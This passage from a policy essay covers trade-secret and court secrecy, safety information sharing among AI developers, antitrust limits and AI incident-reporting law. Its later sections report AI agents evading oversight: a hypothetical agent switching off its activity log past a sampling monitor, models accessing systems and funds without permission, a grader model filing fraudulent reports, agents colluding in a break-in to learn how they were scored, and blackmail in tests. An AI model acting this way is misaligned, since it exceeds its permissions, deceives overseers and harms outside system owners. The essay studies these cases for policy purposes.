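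Even if most of those explanations are true, Colorado could not have enforced its ban while companies could leave ingredient names off their forms. Some fracturing recipes are legitimate trade secrets, but an official who sees only the word "proprietary" cannot tell whether the ingredient is a banned solvent.

### Product defects in sealed court files

A company sued over a dangerous product must usually give internal documents to the other side. It often asks the judge for a protective order, which forbids the recipients to share them. If the lawyers later file the documents in court, the judge can seal them. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) examined the 115 biggest defective-product cases that federal courts had consolidated over 20 years. In about half, judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety. In 85% of those where they sealed it, they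 gave no explanation, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Court Secrecy in Drug Product Liability Cases* (2019).

Opioids are the worst example. West Virginia sued Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, over its marketing of the drug, and the evidence stayed under seal when they settled in 2004. That evidence was about what Purdue had told doctors, not how it made the pills. Doctors kept prescribing OxyContin without seeing the evidence, and no one can say how many deaths earlier publication would have prevented.

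Companies defend the practice openly. Al Cortese, a retired lobbyist, told Reuters that companies need secrecy to control costs, prevent bad publicity and protect trade secrets (*Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets*, 2019). He considered company files private even when they are part of a public court case. In 1994, a Ford lawyer told Congress that misleading allegations do "substantial harm" to the public as well as to defendants.

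The lawyer had a point, because a document chosen by a plaintiff may misrepresent a product, and a frightened patient may stop taking a useful drug. But a company can answer a misleading document by publishing the rest of the file. Only one of Cortese's reasons, the protection of trade secrets, is about competition. Levine (2019), one of the Reuters reporters, accepted in testimony to Congress that courts should protect medical records and secrets like the recipe for Coca-Cola, but contrasted these with undisclosed side effects and car parts that make driving unsafe.

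Judges are supposed to weigh secrecy against the public interest, but often neither side argues for disclosure. The plaintiff's lawyer may get documents sooner by agreeing to keep them private, and a defendant may pay more to settle quietly. Reuters' *How Plaintiff Lawyers Help Corporate America Keep Its Secrets* (2019) describes a woman who spent years trying to expose evidence about the strength of the roofs of General Motors vehicles, after the lawyers who had it did not raise the alarm. Tougher federal roof standards took full effect in 2016. Of the three cases, the sealed court files most clearly show companies using secrecy to limit their liability.

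### How often do secrecy claims fail?

Few agencies check enough trade-secret claims to know how often they are unjustified. In 2005 the GAO reported that EPA challenged about 14 confidentiality claims a year under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and that companies withdrew nearly all of them. EPA chose claims it already suspected, mostly about health and safety studies, so the withdrawal rate can't be applied to all claims. But it suggests that companies made some claims they were not prepared to defend.

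The European Medicines Agency accepted 24% of the commercial redactions that companies proposed in clinical trial reports. This is still the best figure for how often confidentiality claims hold up, because the agency reviewed every claim, not just suspicious ones. Many more claims would presumably succeed in a file full of chemical formulas.

### When publishing a secret means paying for it

A government that wants to publish more must also consider the US Constitution, which forbids it to take private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto objected to EPA's using and disclosing test data it had submitted to get its products approved. The US Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Whether the government had taken that property depended largely on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data,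 and the law had changed twice.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Was disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Protection for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Possibly |
| From October 1, 1978 | Rules that let EPA publish health and safety data | No |

The U.S. Supreme Court held that a company that submitted data after the 1978 rules took effect could not reasonably expect EPA to keep the data secret beyond what those rules promised. The company had knowingly accepted those rules in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide. The government could also disclose data submitted in the middle period, but it might have to pay the company.

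In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts requirement that tobacco companies list each brand's ingredients in order of weight. The companies had long kept these recipes secret, and the law allowed the state to publish the lists if this could help public health. Massachusetts argued that disclosure was a condition of selling tobacco there, as it was for pesticides in *Monsanto*. The judges in the majority did not all give the same reasons for rejecting the requirement. The lead opinion said that letting companies continue a lawful business was not a special benefit the state could trade for their secrets, and that publishing every ingredient, including harmless flavourings, would probably do little for health.

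The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2015 in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. It described *Monsanto* as a case about permission to sell dangerous chemicals, and refused to treat selling raisins as a comparable government benefit.

A legislature's legal position is therefore strongest if it announces the condition before companies hand over their information, applies it to products that need a permit because they are dangerous, and asks only for what people need to protect themselves. Its position is weakest if it publishes information it had promised to keep secret. Most of the evidence Reuters wrote about raises a different question, because a memo about a known defect has little value as a trade secret.

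### Which checks would have helped?

Making companies justify secrecy at the outset works if someone reviews the justification. Freedom would have struggled to explain why a blend of two Dow products needed protection, but nobody had to approve its claim before the spill. Fracturing companies rarely face a serious review either. Regulators cannot examine every claim, so it makes sense to start with those that hide the names of substances the public might drink or breathe. The duty to give reasons already exists in court, but the Reuters figures show that it achieves little when judges do not enforce it.

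Expiry dates, such as EPA's ten-year limit on many claims, end protection for secrets that companies no longer need. They can help a researcher studying cancer near old wells, but not a firefighter who needs the information during an emergency.

Access to trade secrets matters much more in an emergency. Federal workplace rules entitle a doctor treating a poisoned worker to the name of a secret ingredient, but a doctor in Charleston could not have asked about a chemical that Freedom had not mentioned. The water company needed a full list of what was in the tanks before one leaked. The Chemical Safety Board recommended that companies storing chemicals near water intakes give utilities this kind of information in advance. Inspectors and utilities can sign confidentiality agreements, so an honest company loses very little by telling them what it stores.

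Penalties for false trade-secret claims are useful only if regulators catch the companies that make them. EPA and the car safety regulator both make a company official certify that a claim is true, but an official who expects no one to check has little reason to worry about a penalty. An agency could audit a random sample of claims each year, then make any company that did badly pay for a review of all its claims.

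An employee may know about a false claim long before an auditor does. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person cannot be held liable under trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A person may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. An employer that leaves this immunity out of its confidentiality agreements cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the Act.

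The immunity does not cover telling a journalist, a competitor or the public. It applies only to trade secret law, so an employer might still sue for breach of contract. It also may not end a lawsuit quickly. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's case against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer, because it was not yet clear what the employee planned to do with them.

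If the Act had existed in 2014, a Freedom employee who read the whole email could have safely told a state inspector about PPH, because Freedom broke state law by leaving it out. A Halliburton employee who gave the Ohio firefighters the missing names would have been at greater risk, because withholding them was legal and there was no violation to report.

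## What do AI companies share with one another about safety?

The largest American AI developers tell one another about some dangers, but mostly in private and under an agreement they have not published.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

AI developers launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly to set up a secure way of sharing information about risks. It began by drawing attention to work that members had already published. For example, when Anthropic described several jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse), the Forum notified researchers at other member companies. In March 2025, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers, all the members signed a broader agreement, described in the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

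In May 2026 the members of the Frontier Model Forum were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three categories of safety information voluntarily.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
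| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, acting autonomously |

Jailbreaks are the easiest of these to share. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so the recipient can add it to its tests and defences. The sender reveals almost nothing about how it built its model. A private channel also makes more sense than a public database, which would help attackers as much as defenders.

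The agreement permits nine uses of shared information, all for safety or security, including detecting threats, testing models, planning for incidents and improving safeguards. Another lets members use the information in training, for instance to generate artificial examples that correct a known safety gap. If a member learned how a rival's model had become good at hacking, it could design a test for the same ability but could not use the information to make its own model better at hacking. This rule must be hard to enforce, because engineers can't forget what they have read, and the Forum has said little in public about how it checks compliance.

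The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and keep members within antitrust law. The choice of which categories of information to share probably provides much of that protection, since a company can describe an attacker or a jailbreak without revealing its training methods.

Faults that arise in training, like the one at the fictional Larkfield, are harder to share without revealing a company's methods. The Forum defines "vulnerability" broadly enough to cover them, but most of its examples involve outsiders attacking a model, and it has given no public example of members sharing a training fault.

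Outsiders know little about the results. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for prompts about biology and hacking that could have a harmful or a legitimate purpose. Three months later it said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it didn't describe any or say how many warnings members had sent. The claim is plausible, because a jailbreak is often straightforward to fix once a company knows about it, but nobody outside the Forum can check it. In aviation, government auditors have at least counted the airlines that contribute to ASIAS and the flights their data cover.

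The Forum also leaves out companies whose models could be just as dangerous. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), SpaceXAI was not a member in August 2026, nor were any startups or smaller companies. No Chinese developer is a member either, although several release powerful models that anyone can download. The Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier AI developers, but in May it was still working on this.

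### Copying a model through its outputs

AI companies also want to warn each other about copying. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models, but in early 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each reported that outsiders were distilling their models on a large scale without permission. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

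A company that blocks such accounts could help the others by sharing details such as the accounts' network addresses and patterns of use. The Forum's members have done less of this than one might expect. Its director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June 2026 that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, according to Just Security. He said they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

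The safety case for cooperating is that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) adds that when a copier releases its model openly, criminals can use those abilities too. Meserole also said that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Chinese labs also make progress of their own, so the shorter lead does not show how much distillation contributed.

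The companies also have a commercial interest in preventing copying. A cheap imitation takes customers from the original whether or not it is dangerous, so a shared list of suspicious accounts would protect sales as well as public safety. It therefore matters which kinds of copying the companies are allowed to cooperate against.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Schiff and Senator Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, is an attempt to draw that line. It would let companies work together against copying that creates a substantial risk of serious harm, such as help with weapons. They could not cooperate on that ground against a Californian startup that copied a model's skill at writing advertisements. However, the bill also covers any unauthorised access that benefits China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an organisation that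 one of them controls, even if the copied ability is not dangerous. Companies could therefore cooperate against a Chinese state-owned lab that copied the same advertising skill, which may be good industrial policy but has little to do with safety.

### Testing each other's models

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published what they found. Both companies relaxed some of the usual safeguards around their models so that these safeguards would not interfere with the tests.

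Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and each found faults. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own Claude models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which prevented errors but made the models less useful. A company can easily miss the same problems in its tests as in its training, so a rival's tests are a valuable check. The companies gave up little in this exchange, because neither had to explain how it trained its models.

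The companies tested only models that the public could already use. Testing an unreleased model would do more good, since the developer could fix faults before release. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have avoided this because they feared attention from regulators. They also had a commercial reason, since a rival with early access would learn what the next product could do. An independent evaluator can test an unreleased model without giving a rival that information.

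By September 2026 cooperation had apparently widened. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Lehane compared this with the long cooperation between airlines but, according to Kitson, gave no details of what the companies were exchanging.

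The same three companies were also planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. It was unclear what the body could do to a member that broke its rules.

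On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) says that researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that both promptly told the US government. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did not say whether they had shown each other what they found.

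Secrecy here protects systems that still use the weak cryptography as well as the companies' know-how, because publishing the methods could help someone break into those systems. Other developers can still learn from the announcement that a model can find such weaknesses and that they should test for this before release. But developers without access to the findings will find it harder to tell whether their own models could make the same discovery.

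### The antitrust question

Companies that agree not to compete can raise prices or delay better products, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output without considering their possible benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

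*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) concludes that most sharing for safety would probably pass this test, including incident reports and tests of each other's models. Exchanging release dates or pricing plans is riskier because it could help companies avoid competing. An agreement to pause development is the riskiest, because a court could see it as a restriction of output. The risk remains even if an independent auditor tests every company's models and tells them all to stop when one model fails, since each company would still have promised to hold back in response to a competitor's result.

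Companies have little official guidance on how antitrust law applies to collaboration between competitors. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on the subject in December 2024 without replacing them. According to the American Action Forum, the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 and advised businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions in the meantime. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked the agencies to cover AI safety specifically. Just Security reported in August that they had not yet done so. A company can ask the Department of Justice to review a planned collaboration, but an answer often takes months, and the department may decline to say what it would do.

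The legal risk became more concrete on September 18, 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

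Section 1 requires an agreement, and executives do not make one just by each saying in public that they favour a slowdown. But Anthropic went further in an essay quoted in Lawfare, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way that outsiders could verify. The subscribers could describe that as an offer, though they would still have to show that a competitor accepted it.

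### Would an exemption help?

Felstead proposes several ways to reduce the uncertainty. Congress could extend a 1993 law on joint research. Under that law, courts must apply the rule of reason, and companies that register their project pay actual rather than triple damages if they lose. The law does not protect restrictions on output, so he would add an exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. If Congress did nothing, the two agencies could issue new guidelines that protect safety research, and the Department of Justice could invite AI companies to submit their plans for review.

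Restoring the agencies' old guidelines would not be enough. They automatically protected partners that together held no more than 20% of a market, or joint research that faced at least three independent competitors. Felstead doubts that this protection would help the largest AI companies, and concedes that guidance would not stop private lawsuits like the one the subscribers brought.

The Schiff–Banks bill follows the cybersecurity model. It would let companies share information about a list of serious risks, including AI that its developers can no longer control. They could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Department of Justice. If sued, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks. In September 2026, senators tried to add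 an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Just Security's article argues for the bill, and its writers had developed an earlier proposal of their own and advised the sponsors. They point out that the agencies issued a reassuring statement on cybersecurity in 2014, but companies remained so uncertain that Congress had to pass a law the following year. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that a long-term renewal of that law had stalled.

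The bill would also require the Department of Justice to keep companies' notices of planned delays secret. Secrecy makes sense for details of a dangerous ability, but the public has a good reason to know that several competitors have agreed to hold back their products, and for how long.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance would help. One respondent warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another argued that the Supreme Court may already have ruled out trading competition for other benefits. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to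 dangerous work. At least one respondent was open to an exemption. Because the question was about release agreements, the answers are weaker evidence about a narrower exemption for sharing warnings.

The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown agreed by the leading companies could also protect their lead. Sharing jailbreaks carries much less of that risk, especially if smaller companies receive them too.

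Antitrust law is therefore a good explanation for why companies have not agreed to pause, but a weaker one for why they share so few incident reports. Companies have exchanged jailbreaks under the existing law since 2025, and Lehane said in September that collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption. Even Just Security's writers, who consider antitrust fears a central obstacle, accept that competition and personal rivalries may also keep companies from cooperating.

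### Safety research that stays inside

Researchers also complain that companies do useful safety work and never publish it. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former staff told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

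Some reasons for not publishing are innocent. Writing a paper takes researchers away from other work, and many results are too small to justify the effort. A detailed account of a weakness may help attackers. Some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful, so publishing them may help a company's rivals build better products.

Other reasons mainly serve the company. Anthropic drew hostile news coverage in 2025 when it reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, and a company can avoid such coverage by publishing nothing. A company may also want to be the only one with a particular safeguard so that it can advertise a safer product. Sandhaus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that self-driving car companies held back crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

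When a company withholds a safeguard that works, other developers may spend months reinventing it or release models without it. The Forum could share these safeguards with its members in confidence, which would deal with the risk of helping attackers and much of the risk of bad publicity. Companies would still fear helping their main competitors, who are also members, and university researchers would still not see the work.

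## What must AI companies tell regulators and the public, and what may they redact?

AI companies choose what to tell one another, but they have less choice about what to tell governments. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish some safety information and to report some to the state in confidence. New York and Illinois will have similar laws from January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules.

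### Who gets what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what safeguards they apply. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision.

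The company gives the state some information that the public does not see. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. California has exempted all these reports from its public records law, so a newspaper could not obtain one by arguing that its contents were not confidential. From 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.

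The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds require an actual death, injury or catastrophe. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California will therefore receive few reports of near misses, which make up most of the safety information that airlines pool.

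The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) calls the code's commitment on serious incidents the most operationally detailed EU instrument on the subject. Article 73 of the Act sets separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

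| | California | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| Authority only | Incident reports, and summaries of risk from internal use | Full framework and model reports, and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
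| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Keeping safeguards effective, sensitive commercial information |
| Who can contest a redaction | The state's Attorney General, by suing | The AI Office, which has the full version |

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely, including on redaction, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but from 2028 will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. No other state had required this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to the original documents could check whether a company's redactions were justified.

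In California, nobody outside the government can challenge a redaction, because only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Europeans may have slightly more power. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, so a researcher could request a company's full report under the 2001 law on public access that two drug makers tested in court. The Commission could still refuse the request in order to protect commercial interests.

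### Redacting one sentence

California lets a company redact information when "necessary" on one of the grounds in the table. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the original for five years.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company whose agent switched off its activity log, writes this in its report on a new model:

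> The agent switched off its log in 38 of 5,000 test runs because speed made up 30% of its training score. Our monitor checks one run in ten and caught only four of the 38.

It might publish this version:

> The agent switched off its log in 38 of 5,000 test runs because speed made up [training detail: trade secret] of its training score. Our monitor, which checks [sampling rate: cybersecurity], caught only four of those runs.

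The first redaction is easy to defend, since the figure is part of Larkfield's recipe. The second is reasonable too, because someone who wanted to misuse the agent could exploit a low sampling rate. But a reader can estimate that rate from the four cases in 38. Larkfield's lawyers might therefore want to remove "four" as well, which would keep the public from learning the most important fact in the sentence, that the monitor had missed about nine cases in ten.

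Larkfield has no good reason to hide the 38 failures, which are embarrassing but would not help a rival build a better model. If Larkfield redacted the number as a trade secret anyway, the Attorney General would have to become suspicious, obtain the original and sue. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, reviews each commercial redaction before publication.

The company could also leave the sentence out. California requires only a summary of the risk assessments, and a company does not have to mark what it omits from a summary. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Larkfield could not claim that its monitor reliably catches this behaviour. It might be allowed to leave the monitor out entirely.

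### Outside review

An outside reviewer who reads the full version of a report in confidence can tell the public whether the redacted parts matter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done this for Anthropic, which publishes a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

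The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The public version left out some examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk was low, but they had less reason to rely on the monitoring if future models became more dangerous.

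Anthropic could have suppressed the finding, because it had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. Reviewers who depend on a company's permission may still be reluctant to annoy it, and a company that expects a bad review may not invite one.

Anthropic has since given METR more independence. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and kept no veto over their published risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact non-public information. When it redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because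 that evidence could speed up other developers.

Under these terms, METR may state whether Anthropic removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement. Such a statement is more credible than the explanation California requires, because it doesn't come from the company that benefits from the redaction.

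Readers still have to trust METR's judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says she thinks this is a serious weakness. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. If she is right, other researchers need to see the evidence so they can dispute the conclusions and develop better methods. Illinois's auditors will face the same difficulty in 2028. They can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but they will find it much harder to judge whether those were the right tests.

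The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would give officials similar access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A regulator could then see evidence that METR now sees only when a company invites it.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its models misbehaving (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission from a government website, which OpenAI did not name. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In October, a model assigned to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

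Few of these cases would clearly meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, so OpenAI probably disclosed more than the state required. It also published them under its own name and described what the model did. By contrast, an airline's near misses usually reach the public only as part of a total, if at all.

However, OpenAI took months to find or disclose most of the incidents, which dated from May or June. It did not find the June 26 wallet payment until September. The company says it has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from scores) and all evaluations, which implies that some of this activity had gone unmonitored.

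A shorter deadline would not have made much difference, because the deadlines in California and the European code start when a company learns of an incident. A company that discovers a June incident in September and reports it the next day is on time. A company that monitors its models badly will also have less to report than one that monitors them well, so a long list of incidents is not good evidence that a developer is unusually careless. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems, which may help if employees notice the problems.

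Anthropic also missed an incident at first. On July 30 it described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, it came across a set the search had missed and discovered a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

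The January case also shows why companies need to keep records for a long time. EU law requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a slow-building attack on an agent might go unrecognised for longer. Anthropic found its incident about seven months afterwards, when a company that kept transcripts for only six months would already have deleted the relevant ones.

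OpenAI's most serious published incident was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through a message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR investigated under terms set out in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Three investigators, working without payment, made three visits to OpenAI's offices, totaling six days, to answer seven agreed questions. OpenAI could redact their report, but the investigators said the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

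The investigators concluded in their account, published on August 26, that the break-in, which had looked like an attempt to steal the answers to a test, was part of a much larger effort by the agents to work out how the evaluation would score them. Other developers can use that finding to look for similar behaviour in their own agents. OpenAI could have reached the same conclusion itself, but outsiders had less reason to make the incident look simpler or less alarming than it was.

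The Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

California's law would not have solved this problem, even if the breach had met its definition of a critical safety incident. The company would have had to inform a California office, which may pass incident reports to the federal government and state agencies but has no duty to warn the victim. The owner of a breached system needs to know first, because it may have to check its data or close a weakness that someone else could use. A law could require developers to notify the owner within a few days of discovering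 the breach. The developer would have to disclose what the agent reached and when, but not how the agent was trained.

### Borrowing from aviation law

Copying European aviation law could get companies to report more AI incidents. Under the EU's Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers and mechanics must report certain dangerous events within 72 hours. Countries keep personal details out of their national databases, and employers generally may not punish people for what they report. Authorities do not normally bring proceedings over inadvertent violations they learn about only from these reports. The protections do not cover wilful misconduct or extreme disregard of an obvious risk, and criminal law still applies.

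De-identification works well for individuals. An engineer who set up a faulty test is more likely to explain it frankly if her name will not appear in the report. But companies will be hard to disguise. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on input from 23 experts, suggest that reports of attacks on AI agents should include details such as the agent's memory, tools and level of autonomy. Few companies build the most capable models, so an engineer elsewhere may be able to identify the developer from these details.

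Removing those details would also make the report less useful. An incident involving an agent may build up over many steps, and another company can't check for the same fault if it knows only the outcome. The full record is also sensitive because it may contain customers' data or the company's intellectual property. The experts warned that reports could leak and that attackers might target the reporting system. A trusted third party could hold the full record and send other developers a shorter warning, but it would need very good security.

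For incidents that affect outsiders, the drug regulator's approach would make more sense. The regulator withholds the names of doctors and patients but publishes the manufacturer's name. Australia could not have done much with a report that an AI agent had entered a health portal if the report named neither the company nor the portal.

Non-punitive treatment is harder to transfer to AI. A pilot who misreads an altitude gains nothing from the mistake, and punishing him mostly teaches other pilots to keep quiet. AI companies also make honest mistakes, and Anthropic attributed its four incidents to a misconfiguration that connected the models to the internet. But a company chooses how much of its training to monitor, how long to test a model and when to release it, and it may save money or get ahead of a competitor by taking a risk. If reporting the resulting harm protected it from any penalty,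 it could keep that benefit.

The aviation rules do not fully resolve this, because their exceptions cover only the worst conduct. A company could make a bad decision for commercial reasons without coming close to extreme recklessness. It would be better to protect the employee who reports an error while keeping the right to penalise the company for the decisions that made the error likely. California already does some of this. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must let those staff report it anonymously within the company. But the law has no provision for forgiving an engineer who admits to causing a smaller incident.

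Companies have reason to fear that what they disclose will be used against them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A state should be able to bring such a case, but other companies may respond by publishing less about their own incidents. Federal law keeps offshore drillers' equipment reports out of court, but SB 53 does not do the same for AI incident reports. A legislature could add that protection for prompt reports and still let courts use the underlying logs and emails. Companies would then have a reason to report early, but could not use a report to keep the underlying evidence out of court.

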